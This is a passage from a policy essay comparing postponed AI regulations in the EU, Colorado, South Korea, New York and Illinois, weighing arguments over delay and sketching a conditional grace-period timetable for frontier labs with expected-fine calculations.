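| EU Digital Omnibus, high-risk duties | December 2027 or August 2028, after one postponement | Exempt until the design changes significantly | Nothing | None under the postponed rules |
| Colorado | January 2027, after two postponements | No exemption | Nothing for the delay; fix the breach within 60 days once the law applies | None until the law applies |
| South Korea | Open, at least a year from January 2026 | No general exemption | Nothing | All duties apply, without fines |
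| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | After two years, renewable up to ten | Covers the product in the application | Describe the risks and planned safeguards | Report harmful incidents |
| New York | January 2027 | Duties fall on the developer | Nothing | None until the law applies |
| Illinois | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Duties fall on the developer | Nothing | Publish a framework before audits begin |

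None of these policies makes leniency depend on safety work a company has already done. New York and Illinois come closest to the believable deadline in the five-regime example, because their dates have held so far and a lab gains little by rushing out a model.

### The arguments over delay

The lack of technical standards is a strong argument for postponing some of the EU's requirements, but not all of them. The amended law records that the standards were late and that member states were slow to set up enforcement authorities. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that officials wanted companies to have the standards before the requirements took effect. A company that complied earlier might have paid for the wrong tests. But a company can report an accident or keep its test results without a technical standard.

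Cost is the other common argument. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that technology companies said Colorado's original law would lead firms to avoid the state. Crenshaw complains that the state has published no estimate of what the new rules will cost, but without one, business groups also lack an official figure to support their case. The concern is most convincing for small firms, which must pay for legal advice from much lower revenue. It is a weak reason to delay rules for labs. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* explains that New York's law covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

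Supporters of Colorado's delay can also say that it kept the state from enforcing a bad law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes two years of attempts to amend the 2024 Act. The replacement drops most of the Act's requirements for internal governance and impact assessments, and focuses on telling people when software influenced a decision about them, explaining bad outcomes and offering human review. Critics see the same events as a defeat. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, objects that the new law exempts many industries likely to use such software and does not let individuals sue. At the October hearing, EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

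Whether the new law is better depends mostly on what one thinks of impact assessments. The delay did have a clear drawback, though, because the 2024 Act never took effect, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*, and legislators rewrote it without having seen how it worked. Any company that had prepared its assessments in time for February 2026 had paid to meet a standard that its slower rivals never had to meet.

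South Korean legislators are trying to revise the AI Basic Act while it is in force. They introduced nine bills to amend it between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage dangerous models, while another would exempt minor edits, such as colour correction, from labelling. These proposals at least draw on some experience of the law, but a company that expects its duties to change has a reason to put off expensive work.

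Critics of delay argue that each postponement makes the next deadline less believable. Colorado fits this pattern, since companies asked for a third delay ten weeks before the new law was due to start. But the companies also had a legitimate complaint, because the attorney general published revised draft rules on 6 October and the final ones will arrive only shortly before companies have to follow them. A state has to finish its rules on time if it wants people to believe its deadlines.

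Critics also point to harm during the delay. The Omnibus leaves hiring, lending and similar systems without the AI Act's high-risk safeguards sixteen months longer than planned. Discrimination and privacy laws still apply, and neither side has a good measure of how much extra harm the safeguards would have prevented. The argument against delay is stronger for the most capable models, because a single failure could do far more damage.

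If some delay is unavoidable, phasing in the duties seems to serve both sides better than postponing all of them. Even Crenshaw, who would prefer a full year's delay, suggests that Colorado at least start with the most important duties, such as human review.

### A conditional grace period for a lab

Suppose a state adopts a rule on 1 March 2027 requiring that outside experts test every lab's most capable models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks and evade human control. The rule applies from 1 July, with a year's grace for labs that keep to a timetable.

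| Date | What the lab must do | What happens if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | List its covered models, including those only its staff use, and start reporting serious incidents within 72 hours | The state can fine it at once, because the grace period does not cover reporting |
| 1 November 2027 | Hire an outside tester and send the state a test plan | It loses the grace period, and the state can fine it for untested models |
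| 1 March 2028 | Send the state the tester's full results for its most capable model | It loses the grace period and cannot release a more capable model until it sends them |
| 1 July 2028 | Have test results for every covered model it still offers or uses, whatever the launch date | Ordinary fines apply, and they double for a second breach within three years |

The firm in the five-regime example would finish this programme even though it doubts the final deadline. It might see a 0.6 chance that the state acts against a single lab for missing the November date but only a 0.3 chance that the July 2028 date holds, because withdrawing one company's relief is a smaller step than starting to fine a whole industry. Missing the November date would then carry an expected fine of 0.6 × 80 = 48, more than the programme's entire cost of 30. If that cost is split equally between the last three dates,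 the firm has only 10 left to spend after meeting the March date. Stopping at that point would save the 10 but carry an expected fine of 0.3 × 80 = 24, so the firm completes the tests.

If the state gives in and postpones the July date at the last minute, the firm will already have done two-thirds of the work. The plan fails if the firm believes the chance that the state will act in November is below 0.375, so the state should be ready to make an example of the first lab that misses the deadline.

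Two further conditions would help during a capability surge. A lab would get no grace for a model it rates in its highest danger category for cyberattacks, and would have to finish testing it before launch. This would give labs a reason to underrate their models, but the outside tester's results would expose some of the underrating. The state could announce at the start that it would grant at most one extension, of six months, only if there were too few qualified testers and only to labs that had met the earlier deadlines.

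Labs would be more open if they could report weaknesses without risking a fine. The state could promise not to penalise a weakness that a lab finds during the grace period, reports promptly and fixes by an agreed date, as long as it has not harmed anyone. The EPA offered industrial sites a similar deal, and Short and Toffel's results suggest that this approach would work best if officials also inspected labs.

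The state would need staff who can tell a thorough test from a superficial one. Colorado's legislature gave the attorney general $46,190 for the new AI law in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of an extra employee.
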